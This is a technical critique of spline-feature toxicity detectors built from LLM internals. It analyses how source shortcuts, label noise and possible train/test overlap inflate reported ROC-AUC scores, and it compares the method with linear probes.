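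They took about 300 GSM8K-Zero questions that Llama 3 models had answered incorrectly and put one to ten worked examples in front of each. GSM8K-Zero is a set of school mathematics questions designed to need no calculation. The more the intrinsic dimension at the last layer rose, the more often the model answered correctly. The first-layer dimension rose with any added text and did not predict success. When they added random tokens or scrambled examples to the 8-billion-parameter model's prompts, the last-layer dimension rose by less than 60 or fell, and the model answered about 40% of the questions correctly.

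That 40% is a high baseline, given that the model had failed all these questions before and the added text was meaningless. The relationship is also only a correlation, because a relevant example could attract more attention and help with the answer even if the number of regions had no effect. Cosentino and Shekkizhar counted regions only in small networks fitted to a sine curve. Llama 3 has gated layers, for which the number of regions is a poor measure of what a layer can compute.

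Published uses of the seven features on other properties of text, such as truthfulness or sentiment, are hard to find. *TriLens* (2026) takes a similar approach to detecting hallucinations, training a simple classifier on three numbers per layer that measure how uncertain the model's next-word prediction is at that layer. This gives 84 features for a model with 28 layers and 126 for one with 42, about a thirtieth of the size of the raw internal vectors that earlier detectors used. These features have a more obvious link to hallucination than the share of "on" neurons has to toxicity, since a model's prediction may well be split between several continuations when it hallucinates.

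## Detecting toxicity in a mixed collection of texts

The spline features' success at identifying a text's source complicates the toxicity results, because Balestriero and colleagues tested toxicity detection on texts from several sources. Their collection, which they call Omni-Toxic in the 2024 version of the paper, combines Wikipedia comments, documents from the Pile and Dolly questions. They compared their detectors with six public ones, all fine-tuned versions of smaller language models:

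| Detector | Training data | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, 32 layers, logistic regression | 70% of this collection | 99.18% |
| Mistral-7B, 32 layers, logistic regression | 70% of this collection | 98.45% |
| Llama2-7B, 3 layers, random forest | 70% of this collection | 94.68% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 layers, random forest | 70% of this collection | 93.73% |
| s-nlp | About 2 million examples from three Jigsaw data sets | 82.08% |
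| ToxRoberta | Implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) | 79.87% |
| citizenlab | Jigsaw comments | 78.38% |
| martin-ha | Toxic comments | 73.57% |
| nicholasKluge | Texts with toxicity ratings | 73.48% |
| unitary | Three Jigsaw competitions | 65.20% |

The paper's text gives 95.68% instead of 94.68% for the three-layer Llama2-7B detector. This is probably a typo, because only the lower figure fits the 12.6-point lead over the best public classifier that is also reported in the text.

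The comparison gives the spline detectors an advantage because they were trained on texts from the same collection as the test texts, while the public classifiers were used as downloaded. A classifier trained on the collection can learn any difference between the collection's toxic and non-toxic halves, including differences unrelated to toxicity.

### Which texts count as non-toxic

The toxic half contains the Jigsaw comments with at least one toxicity label and a set of spiked documents. Balestriero and colleagues made the spiked documents by inserting a random toxic ToxiGen statement at a random position in each of their 20,000 Pile documents. The non-toxic half contains the same 20,000 documents without the insertions, along with the Dolly questions.

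The paper is inconsistent about whether its toxicity evaluations included the clean Jigsaw comments. The main text lists them among the non-toxic texts, but according to a caption in the appendix, the evaluations omitted them. The table below that caption gives new scores with the comments included. In the December 2023 version, the caption refers to the figure that contains the headline scores.

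The scores are about nine or ten points lower when the clean comments are included. Llama2-7B gets 89.80% with logistic regression and 89.15% with a random forest, and Mistral-7B gets 88.14% and 87.76%. The same features and classifier are very unlikely to get both 99.18% and 89.80% on the same mixture of texts, so the caption is almost certainly right and the headline result excludes the clean comments.

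Every Jigsaw comment in the collection is toxic and every Dolly question is non-toxic, so a classifier can label all of these texts correctly by recognising their source. This makes toxicity much easier to detect in the mixed collection. A classifier using the spline features can identify the source almost perfectly.

### What source recognition alone would score

The calculation requires the size of each group. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) count 223,549 Jigsaw comments, 201,081 clean and 22,468 with at least one label. Balestriero and colleagues had the same number of clean comments, so they evidently pooled Kaggle's training and test sets. They also used 15,011 Dolly questions.

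Now imagine a detector that recognises sources and nothing else. It ranks every Jigsaw comment above every Pile document and every Pile document above every Dolly question. Within the Pile, it guesses. ROC-AUC is the share of toxic/non-toxic pairs that a detector ranks correctly:

| Toxic text | Non-toxic text | Pairs (millions) | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comment | Original Pile document | 449.4 | 30.2% | All |
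| Jigsaw comment | Dolly question | 337.3 | 22.7% | All |
| Spiked Pile document | Dolly question | 300.2 | 20.2% | All |
| Spiked Pile document | Original Pile document | 400.0 | 26.9% | Half |

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{449.4 + 337.3 + 300.2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 400.0}{1{,}486.9} \approx 0.865 .$$

A detector with no information about toxicity would therefore score 86.5%, more than any of the six public classifiers. This score does not depend much on the exact counts. It would still be 84% with 16,000 toxic comments, roughly the number in Kaggle's training set alone.

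A similar calculation may explain why the public classifiers did so badly. A detector that ranked all the toxic comments first but could not distinguish between the other texts would score 76.5%, which is within the range of the public classifiers' scores. Several of these classifiers had trained on Jigsaw comments, so they were probably good at detecting toxic comments and poor at detecting a single statement in a long document. Models of this type also usually accept at most 512 tokens, half as many as the spline detectors received.

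Source recognition cannot account for the whole headline score, however. Let $a$ be a detector's ROC-AUC on spiked against original Pile documents. If it ranks all other pairs correctly, its overall score is

$$1 - 0.269\,(1-a).$$

An overall score of 99.18% requires $a$ to be about 97%, or higher if there are any mistakes on the other pairs. The same calculation gives at least 94% for Mistral-7B with all layers, 80% for Llama2-7B with three layers and 77% for Mistral-7B with three layers. So the features must be very good at distinguishing a document with one inserted statement from a document without one.

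### How can averages reveal one sentence?

This result is surprising for such coarse features. The original and spiked documents have the same topics and formatting and nearly the same lengths, so only the inserted statement can separate them. According to Hartvigsen and colleagues, ToxiGen statements average about 90 characters. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports about 0.29 GPT-2 tokens per byte of text, so a typical statement has about 26 tokens, or 2.5% of a text that fills the 1,024-token limit.

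If the statement's tokens switched on an average of two percentage points more neurons than the other tokens, the document's mean share would rise by only 0.05 points. Ordinary differences between a patent and a computer program are probably much larger. Balestriero and colleagues describe the features as "a very aggressive dimensionality reduction", best suited to coarse-grained tasks. They cite the Omni-Toxic result as evidence that the features can still separate toxic from non-toxic documents, but finding one sentence in a long document is a fine-grained task.

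Attention may explain some of the effect. Every token after the inserted statement can attend to it, so the statement can change the vectors, and therefore the sign codes, of far more than 26 tokens. This influence could build up over the layers, which would be consistent with the scores being better with 32 layers than with three. But the two detectors also use different classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

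The 1,024-token limit makes the high score harder to explain. At the average rate that Gao and colleagues report, 1,024 tokens are about 3.4 KiB of text. The average court opinion in the Pile is 15 KiB long, and the average research preprint is 47 KiB. A statement at a random position in a preprint of that length would have only a 7% chance of falling within the limit.

Many other Pile documents are short. If every document had the average length for its source, truncation would remove about 18% of the statements, leaving those spiked documents identical to their originals. A detector that found all the remaining statements but had to guess about these documents would score about 91% within the Pile and 97.6% overall, below the reported 99.18%.

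A classifier could recover some of the loss by giving higher scores to texts that fill all 1,024 tokens, since only those can have had their statement cut off. More simply, Balestriero and colleagues may have truncated the documents before inserting the statements, in which case no statements would be cut off.

Another doubt is that the detector may respond to statements that readers would not call toxic. Human raters confirmed only about two-thirds of ToxiGen's toxic labels from ordinary sampling. A detector that responded only to statements readers consider toxic would therefore have to guess on about a third of the spiked documents. It could score no higher than about 84% within the Pile, but the headline result requires a score of 97% there.

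This is not strong evidence that the classifier responds to something other than toxicity, because the confirmation rate is uncertain. Hartvigsen and colleagues write in their abstract that annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. At that rate, the limit would be about 97%, which is just compatible with the headline result.

An inserted statement is out of place whether or not it is toxic. A remark about an ethnic group in the middle of a computer program changes the subject, vocabulary and style, and if it is inserted mid-sentence, it also splits that sentence. In both ToxiGen statements that Balestriero and colleagues use as examples elsewhere in the paper, the group's name starts with a lowercase letter, which would be unusual in a patent or a medical abstract. A classifier that detected such disruptions could get a high score without any information about toxicity.

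Each Pile document appears in the collection twice, once with an inserted statement and once without. If the 70/30 split was random, about 42% of these pairs were divided between the training and test data. This overlap could lower the test score, rather than inflate it as shared documents often do, because the two copies have different labels. A classifier that memorised training documents would tend to mislabel their copies in the test set. The overlap still makes it harder to know how the detector would perform on new documents.

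### Controls for the inserted statements

The most useful control would be to insert harmless text. ToxiGen is well suited to this because its benign half concerns the same groups. A researcher could make four versions of each Pile document and compare the scores that the trained classifier gives them:

| Inserted text | What it would mean if the score rose as much as for a toxic statement |
|---|---|
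| None | (baseline) |
| Toxic ToxiGen statement | (the effect to explain) |
| Benign ToxiGen statement about the same group | The classifier responds to mentions of the group, GPT-3's style or the interruption |
| Sentence from a different Pile document | The classifier responds to text that does not fit |

The toxic and benign statements should have similar lengths, because a classifier might otherwise use length to tell them apart. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that benign statements about women average 64 characters and toxic ones 81.

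The researcher should then train a new classifier to separate documents with toxic statements from documents with benign ones. Its ROC-AUC would measure toxicity detection much better than the present score does. All versions of a document should go on the same side of the training/test split, and all insertions should fall within the first 1,024 tokens. Using only statements that human raters have confirmed as toxic or benign would remove the uncertainty about the labels.

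A score close to 97% for the new classifier would mean that the features contain detailed information about toxic language, while a score close to 50% would mean that the test on spiked documents measured only whether the features can reveal an interruption.

### Why clean comments lower the score

Balestriero and colleagues used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the features of toxic and non-toxic texts in different colours. The colours separated much less clearly when the plot included the clean Jigsaw comments. They attribute this to the "large amount of mislabelling" in the Jigsaw data.

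Some of the Jigsaw labels are wrong. Van Aken and colleagues trained an ensemble of classifiers on the data, and it flagged 1,581 comments as toxic that were labelled clean. They examined 200 of these and judged 53% to be toxic, which suggests about 840 labelling errors among the 1,581. The total must be higher, because they did not check the comments labelled clean that the ensemble had not flagged.

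But mislabelling would have to be far more common to explain a score of 89.80%. If a share $q$ of the non-toxic set were actually toxic, a perfect detector would rank those texts among the toxic ones. It would get half of the pairs that include them wrong, so its ROC-AUC would be $1 - q/2$. A score of 89.80% would therefore require $q$ to be 20.4%. The non-toxic set has 236,092 texts when it includes the clean comments, so about 48,000 of the comments would have to be mislabelled. That is 24% of all the clean comments and more than twice the number of comments labelled toxic.

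Other classifiers also do well with the same labels. Van Aken and colleagues obtained a ROC-AUC of 96.2% with a logistic regression on short word sequences, 97.5% with one on character sequences and 98.3% with their best neural network. They trained and tested only on Jigsaw comments, which is a different task from Omni-Toxic, but such scores would be impossible if a quarter of the clean labels were wrong in an unpredictable way. Balestriero and colleagues' explanation is also hard to reconcile with the 99.88% they report for the Kaggle competition.

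The loss of the source shortcut explains the drop more simply. Once the non-toxic set includes clean comments, 45% of all pairs consist of a toxic and a clean Jigsaw comment, and recognising the source doesn't help to rank these. The best ranking by source alone then puts Pile documents first, Jigsaw comments second and Dolly questions last, and scores only 71%. The same explanation fits the t-SNE plots, because without the clean comments colour largely matches source, so groups that differ only in source can look like groups that differ in toxicity.

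The score of 89.80% is still well above 71%, so the features contain information about more than a text's source. The classifier's ROC-AUC on pairs of Jigsaw comments is at least 77%, the value it would have if all its mistakes were on those pairs. The spiked documents contribute little to this result, because comparisons between spiked and original documents make up only 4% of the pairs. Guessing on all of them would lower the score by two points.

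A shortage of labels does not seem to limit the detector. When Balestriero and colleagues used only 5% of the training labels, logistic regression on Llama2-7B's features scored 87.82%, two points lower than with all the labels. The random forest fell from 89.15% to 71.50%, about what a classifier would score by recognizing only the source of each text.

Every comment the headline detector received in training was toxic, so it may have learned to flag the style of Wikipedia discussions. A researcher could test this with the 201,081 missing clean comments by setting the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of the Pile and Dolly texts, then counting how many clean comments it flags. If it flagged most of them, it would be useless for moderating Wikipedia discussions, despite its ROC-AUC of 99.18%.

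## Telling types of toxicity apart on the Jigsaw comments

The Jigsaw texts are all Wikipedia comments, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by recognising their source. Balestriero and colleagues ran two experiments on this data, with a separate score for each of the six toxicity labels. The average ROC-AUC was at most 86.3% in one experiment and 99.88% in the other, which is about one percentage point above the winning score in the Kaggle competition.

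### The two experiments

For the first experiment, they set aside 30% of Kaggle's training set as test data. They trained a linear classifier using labels for only 2%, 5% or 10% of the remaining comments (roughly 2,200, 5,600 or 11,200) and averaged the results over three random splits.

For the second, they kept Kaggle's split between training and test data and used all 159,571 labelled training comments. They also switched to gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

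The table shows ROC-AUC in percent. The comment counts come from *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) and cover Kaggle's training and test sets together.

| Label | Comments | Llama2-7B, 2% of labels | 5% | 10% | Llama2-7B, Kaggle's split | Llama2-70B, Kaggle's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 21,384 | 81.82 | 85.79 | 87.32 | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 82.31 | 87.38 | 91.49 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
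| Obscene | 12,140 | 83.18 | 87.48 | 89.38 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Threat | 689 | 65.53 | 68.59 | 75.81 | 99.31 | 99.19 |
| Insult | 11,304 | 81.63 | 87.08 | 88.95 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 71.24 | 79.92 | 84.85 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | | 77.62 | 82.71 | 86.30 | 99.88 | 99.86 |

Mistral-7B, which appears only in the first experiment, averaged 74.0%, 81.4% and 86.1%. With 2% of the labels, it scored 55% on threats, barely better than chance.

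Threats are hard to identify partly because they are rare. Only about 0.3% of comments contain one, so 2% of the labels include about seven threats. If the classifier used self-training, as in the experiment on text sources, the unlabelled comments may have made threats even harder to identify. A classifier trained on seven threats will give nearly every comment a low probability of being one. It would then add most of the 300 or more unlabelled threats to its training data as non-threats.

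Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. Severe toxicity is slightly rarer than identity hate but scored 11 points higher with 2% of the labels, and with 10% it had the best score of all six types. The most abusive comments may contain obvious patterns, such as long runs of capital letters or one insult pasted many times, that affect even coarse averages.

### High scores without telling types apart

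A high score for threats does not require a classifier to distinguish threats from insults, because about 90% of the comments without a threat are clean. Imagine a detector that ranks every toxic comment above every clean one but orders the toxic comments at random. Of the 223,549 comments, 22,468 have at least one label. For a label that applies to $n$ comments, the detector would score

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{22{,}468-n}{223{,}549-n}.$$

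A detector that has no information about types scores 95.1% for threats, 95.4% for severe toxicity and identity hate, 97.4% for insults, 97.6% for obscenity and 99.7% for the general "toxic" label, an average of 96.8%. Every score in the first experiment is well below this level, so that experiment gives little evidence that the features can distinguish types.

The second experiment would be strong evidence if its scores are right. Severely toxic comments normally have the "toxic" label too, so the classifier has to separate them from about 19,000 comments that are toxic but not severely so, which make up 9% of the comments without the "severe" label. A score that rounds to 100.0% means that at most 0.05% of pairs are in the wrong order. Even if every one of those pairs included one of the 19,000 comments, the ROC-AUC for severely toxic against merely toxic comments would be at least 99.4%.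 The two groups differ only in degree, and raters are unlikely to agree on the difference that consistently.

A more direct test would leave out the clean comments and measure how well a classifier ranks, say, threats above other toxic comments.

### The Kaggle competition

Balestriero and colleagues compare their score of 99.88% with the winning score of 98.85%. They point out that the winners needed elaborate combinations of models, while their own method used one classifier and no extra data.

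The test set and the evaluation metric both changed during the competition. According to a competitor's account, *Kaggle* (2018), some of the test data turned out to be public already, so Jigsaw collected and labelled a new test set, which differed slightly from the training set. The organisers also switched the metric to ROC-AUC, and *toxic comments classification*, a participant's code repository, dates this change to 30 January 2018.

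More than 4,500 teams took part, and the scores near the top were very close:

| Approach | Average ROC-AUC | Average share of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| NB-SVM, a linear classifier on word counts | 98.21% | 1.79% |
| Best single model | 98.69% | 1.31% |
| Winning team | 98.85% | 1.15% |
| Spline features of Llama2-7B, boosted trees | 99.88% | 0.12% |

The winning team translated comments into other languages and back to get more training examples. It also labelled the test comments with its own model and trained on those labels, which raised its score from 98.80% to 98.85%. Its final system made about a third fewer errors than a simple word-count classifier. The boosted trees made nine-tenths fewer errors than the winning system, using only 224 summary numbers per comment.

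Later models did not improve scores by as much. Hanu and Thewlis, who built the Detoxify toxicity classifiers at the company Unitary, report an average of 98.64% for their main model on this challenge. That model takes the comments themselves as input rather than a summary of neuron states.

Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B both score so close to 100% that their scores could hardly differ, even if one model were better. An error in the evaluation would also probably affect both. Their nearly equal scores are therefore weak evidence for Balestriero and colleagues' claim that the method scales to larger models. The experiment with few labels leaves more room for a difference, but the paper does not report it for Llama2-70B.

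### Near-perfect scores and noisy labels

The official test set has about 58,000 comments without the "toxic" label. If a dozen of them were actually toxic, a detector that ranked all comments by their true toxicity would score 99.99%. If more than about twenty were toxic, that detector could not reach the reported score.

The real number is probably much higher. Van Aken and colleagues checked flagged comments, and their results suggested that about 840 of the comments labelled clean, or at least 0.4% of them, were toxic. At that rate, the official test set would contain more than 200 such comments, and a detector that ranked comments by true toxicity could score no more than 99.8%. A classifier could beat this limit by learning the raters' habits, including their mistakes, but only if those mistakes were highly predictable.

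Close votes are another problem. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) uses a related set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments with about ten raters each, and reports disagreement on many of them. It counts a comment as toxic if at least three raters call it toxic and they outnumber those who call it healthy. A comment with three votes for toxic, two for healthy and five for neither is toxic under this rule but clean under the majority rule that TensorFlow describes for the Kaggle data. A classifier would have to predict the outcome of nearly all close votes from the text to score 99.99%.

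The score is also hard to reconcile with the 89.80% that the same features reached when the mixed collection included clean Jigsaw comments.

### What could explain the gap

The two Jigsaw experiments use different classifiers, numbers of labels and test data, so comparing their results does not show the effect of any one of these differences.

Training on 10% of the labels instead of 2% reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 22.4% to 13.7%. If errors kept falling at the same rate, training on all the labels would leave about 6% of pairs wrongly ordered, a ROC-AUC of 94%. A linear classifier with 224 inputs would probably stop improving before that point.

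Boosted trees might be a better classifier because they can use combinations of features that a linear classifier cannot. Random forests can use them too, but they did slightly worse than logistic regression on the mixed collection. To help, boosting would have to find a great deal of information that the forests missed.

**Unscored comments.** Kaggle's test file contains 153,164 comments, but only 63,978 counted towards the score. The label file marks the other 89,186 with −1, and anyone using the file has to remove those comments. TensorFlow's copy of the dataset leaves them out. Balestriero and colleagues say only that they used the official test set.

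Other papers are not always clear about this either. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) lists a development set of 63,977 comments and a test set of 89,185, which are one fewer than the numbers of scored and unscored comments, respectively. Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*, describe a test on all 153,164 comments. However, their accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if 9.8% of the comments were toxic. That is about the share among the scored comments, so they probably excluded the unscored ones.

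Leaving in the unscored comments would be more likely to lower the score than to raise it. If the software treated −1 as "clean" and a tenth of these comments were toxic, even a perfect detector could score only about 97%. If it treated −1 as "toxic", tens of thousands of harmless comments would count as toxic, and the score would be far lower.

Overlap between the training and test data could produce scores like these, because boosted trees can score close to 100% on comments they were trained on, even when the labels are noisy. Rare labels are the easiest to memorise, which fits the 100% for severe toxicity and identity hate but not the lower score for threats. There is no direct evidence that test comments got into the training data by mistake.

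None of these explanations is established, and a published attempt to reproduce the 99.88% is hard to find. Few papers use the same test. According to *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), most published Jigsaw results come from splitting the labelled training comments, as in the first experiment. Kaggle released the test labels only after the competition.

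The paper gives the code for the seven features, but it describes the classifier only as gradient-boosted trees. A reproduction could start from TensorFlow's copy of the data, remove any comment that appears in both sets, and run both classifiers on both splits. It could also check for overlap by randomly shuffling the labels of all the comments before training. A sound evaluation should then give a ROC-AUC of about 50%, while a classifier that had memorised test comments would score higher.

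### Using disagreements to find wrong labels

Balestriero and colleagues also used their classifier to look for wrong labels in Kaggle's training set. They printed five flagged comments and called all of them clearly mislabelled, though the case of "What is wrong with you?" is debatable.

The method is a sensible way to decide which labels to check first. But any imperfect classifier will disagree with some correct labels, so a disagreement alone cannot show whether the label or the classifier is wrong. Balestriero and colleagues do not say how many comments the classifier flagged or how many of those they read, so five good examples could come from ten flagged comments or from a thousand.

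The share of flagged labels that prove wrong varies widely between data sets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares the predictions of eleven models with a full review of the labels in a collection of scanned documents. When every label that differed from a model's prediction was flagged, between 38% and 53% of the flagged labels were wrong, depending on the model, and most of the wrong labels went unflagged. For the image collection in *Wake Vision* (2024), only 12% to 16% of the labels flagged by a more selective method were wrong.

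Someone who knows that a classifier has called a comment toxic may look for a reason to agree, and a comment like "What is wrong with you?" can sound hostile or concerned. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, guarded against this when they checked ten well-known data sets. They flagged possible errors using predictions from models that had not been trained on those items. Five crowd workers then saw each flagged item with the original and predicted labels in random order, and could also answer "both" or "neither". The researchers counted the original label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

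On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels. The rate was 55% for film reviews but only 15% for handwritten digits. The workers also made mistakes, such as accepting the prediction "scorpion" for a picture labelled "tick" that showed a camel spider, which is neither.

A blind check of the Jigsaw comments should also include comments the classifier did not flag. Raters would see flagged and unflagged comments labeled "clean" in random order, without the labels or predictions, and answer Jigsaw's original question. If they called 50% of the flagged comments toxic and 5% of the unflagged ones, the classifier would be good at finding wrong labels. If the two rates were similar, its disagreements with the labels would be weak evidence that the labels were wrong.

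## Comparison with linear probes on the residual stream

A linear probe is a simpler way to detect toxicity from a language model's internals. A researcher takes the residual stream at some layer, reduces each prompt's token vectors to one vector, usually by averaging them, and fits a logistic regression to the results. A probe uses the same forward pass as the spline features and needs no theory of regions, which makes it the natural baseline. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* does not report a probe baseline, and its benchmark compares the spline detectors only with fine-tuned text classifiers. None of the probe studies described below computes spline features, so the two methods can be compared only mathematically and through results from different data.

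### The case against probes

Balestriero and colleagues give two reasons to seek alternatives to classifiers trained on a model's vectors. These classifiers need labels, which may be noisy and expensive, and the researcher has to know which vectors to use, which becomes harder as models grow.

The first objection applies equally to the spline detectors. Both methods need labels to train the classifier, though not to compute the seven features or record the residual stream. The main toxicity detectors were trained on 70% of the collection. It would be more useful to compare how many labels each method needs.

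The choice of layer is a real difficulty for probes, but a manageable one. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured what a poor choice costs on a different task, detecting hallucinated answers. They ran correct and hallucinated answers from three data sets through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained logistic regressions on the last token's vector:

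| Layers used | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best layer, known only afterwards | 0.952 |
| All layers, predictions averaged | 0.944 |
| Five layers chosen by cross-validation, predictions averaged | 0.954 |

Always taking the middle layer cost about one point. Cross-validation removed even that loss, and took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

A probe can also avoid the choice of layer by reading every layer at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the vectors from all layers of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 into one long input. Their probe detects conversations that give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it performed worse with fewer layers. The spline method uses all layers by default, but its three-layer shortcut also requires choosing layers.

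### A learned direction and a fixed one

A probe on a prompt's average vector $\bar{x}$ computes the score

$$v\cdot\bar{x} + c .$$

Training sets the direction $v$ and the constant $c$ so that toxic texts score higher than clean ones. The share of neurons that are on is roughly the same kind of read-out, but the model's weights fix its direction in advance.

To derive this, take a token that enters a layer of $m$ neurons as the vector $x$. Neuron $k$ has the gate weight vector $w_k$ and the pre-activation $x\cdot w_k$. The average pre-activation is

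$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m x\cdot w_k = x\cdot\bar{w}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m w_k ,$$

so it depends only on the average gate vector $\bar{w}$. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the token's $m$ pre-activations. If they follow a roughly normal distribution, the share above zero is

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar{w}\cdot x}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

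The accuracy of this approximation depends on the shape of the distribution. In the four-neuron example, $\bar{w}$ is $(0.25, 1)$. For the token $(3,1)$, the average pre-activation is 1.75 and the spread is 2.28, so the formula gives 0.78, while the true share is 0.75. For $(-2,1)$, it gives 0.60 instead of 0.5. In a layer with 11,008 neurons, the share can change in much smaller steps, but a lopsided distribution would still cause errors. If most pre-activations were slightly negative and a few were large and positive, the average could be positive with far fewer than half the neurons on.

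The spread $s$ also varies between tokens. Doubling $x$ doubles both $\bar{w}\cdot x$ and $s$, so the estimated share stays the same, as it should in a layer without biases. If the gate vectors scatter equally in all directions around their average, $s$ is proportional to the length of $x$, and the estimated share depends only on the angle between $x$ and $\bar{w}$.

At a typical share of 0.3, the ratio $\bar{w}\cdot x/s$ is about −0.52, and raising it by 0.03 raises the share by about one percentage point. The curve $\Phi$ is almost straight over such small changes, so if $s$ is similar for all tokens, the mean share gives nearly the same information as the projection $\bar{w}\cdot\bar{x}$ of the average vector. A logistic regression on the mean shares from all 32 layers is then close to an all-layer probe with a fixed direction and one learned strength per layer. A full probe on the same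 MLP inputs could also learn those weights if they were the best ones.

The derivation gives no reason for $\bar{w}$ to point towards toxicity. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/64, so an unrelated direction captures very little of any difference between texts. Trained weights are not random, and any of the 32 layers could have a useful direction. Still, a fixed read-out should work best for differences that are large or affect many directions, and formatting and vocabulary are more likely to cause such differences than a hostile tone is.

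The other features do contain information that a probe on the average vector misses. The prompt with the tokens $(3,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ has the same average, $(0.5, 1)$, as a prompt in which both tokens are $(0.5, 1)$, so every probe on the average gives the two prompts the same score. Their spline features differ because all four neurons are on for both tokens in the second prompt, which makes the mean share 1 instead of 0.625 and the standard deviation zero. Conversely, the tokens $(-2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ have identical spline features, but a probe can easily separate them.

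The boundary distances probably add less. Under the same normal approximation, and with gate vectors of length 1, a token's expected boundary distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[d] \approx \frac{s}{2m\,\varphi(\bar{w}\cdot x/s)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. This expression contains only $s$, which mostly reflects the vector's length, and the ratio that already determines the share. The rest of a token's distance depends on which neuron happens to be nearest to switching.

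### Fewer weights, fewer labels?

A logistic regression on Llama2-7B's spline features has 224 weights, excluding the bias. A linear probe on one layer has 4,096, and a probe on all 32 layers has 131,072. A classifier with fewer weights is less likely to overfit a small training set, so the spline features could have an advantage when labels are scarce.

A probe can get much of the same protection from a penalty on large weights. Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression scored 0.928 on hallucinations without a penalty and 0.952 with a strong one. Compressing each vector to three numbers first worked better than using the full vector with 200 labelled examples or fewer, but worse with 500 or more. If the hallucination results carry over, an advantage for spline features would show up with a few hundred labels. The "1% labels" experiment on text sources used 1,564, which is beyond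 that range.

The three numbers in that experiment came from directions chosen with the help of labels. Lee and colleagues also tested summaries chosen without labels, which are closer in spirit to spline features. They suspected that throwing away the raw vectors would lose the signal, and the results support this:

| Input to the hallucination detector | Numbers per text | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
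| Shape of the curve of vector length across layers | 12 | 0.773 |
| Length ratios and cosines between neighbouring layers | 108–124 | 0.798 |
| Projection on one direction learned from labels | 1 | 0.834 |
| Full vector at the best layer | 3,584–4,096 | 0.952 |

A single number outperformed more than a hundred geometric ones because labels were used to choose what it measured. The study did not include firing shares or boundary distances, and toxicity changes a text's vocabulary more than a hallucination does, so the gap may be quite different for spline features. Still, a rich set of layer-by-layer statistics can miss most of what a plain probe detects.

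### Probes and signs for toxicity

The most direct evidence on toxicity comes from *The Signs Were Always There*, which compares a linear probe with a detector based on the signs of individual entries in the residual stream. The detector counts how often each entry is positive in toxic and in clean training prompts. If $s_j$ is the sign of entry $j$ for a new prompt, the standard way to combine such counts is

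$$\text{score} = \sum_j \log\frac{P(s_j \mid \text{toxic})}{P(s_j \mid \text{clean})} .$$

Each entry votes, and entries whose sign differs more between the two classes have more influence. The method discards the size of every entry but keeps track of which entry is which. The experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and eight models. Four of them are shown here:

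| Model | Linear probe | Sign count, best layer | Sign count, early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The early layers are 12% of the way through the model, or 17% for Pythia. Across the eight models, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.95 and the best sign counts scored 0.90 to 0.93. If the experimenters picked the best layers by their test scores, both sets of figures are slightly too high.

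These scores are lower than the 0.99 that the spline detector reached on the mixed collection using all layers of Llama2-7B, but the tasks are too different to rank the methods by these scores. RealToxicityPrompts does not pair toxic comments from one website with clean documents from another, so recognising a text's source helps a detector much less.

The small gap between signs and full values supports one idea behind spline features, that on/off information can be enough to detect toxicity, but it does not support averaging the signs. In another experiment, *The Signs Were Always There* replaces every entry of the final residual stream vector with plus or minus one before the model predicts the next word. Mistral-7B kept 93.5% of its top-five accuracy. Accuracy fell to zero when the signs were shuffled between entries, although shuffling leaves the share of positive signs unchanged.

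The same is true of MLP neurons. The paper takes the sign of each SwiGLU neuron's output, which multiplies the gate by the second projection, and uses these signs to recognise 171 concepts, such as animals and emotions, from single words. In Mistral-7B, the average ROC-AUC was 0.994 with neuron signs and 0.993 with residual stream signs. Yet the overall share of positive products in Llama-3.1-8B, reported earlier, was close to 50% in every layer, so the information in these products lies almost entirely in which neurons are positive rather than how many.

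Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained probes to detect toxicity in a model's own replies. They prompted a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. For each reply, they averaged the vectors of up to 64 generated tokens. The labels came from a text classifier from the company Unitary, so the probes learned to predict that classifier's output, not human ratings. They used 500 replies for each probe and chose the layer with a validation set.

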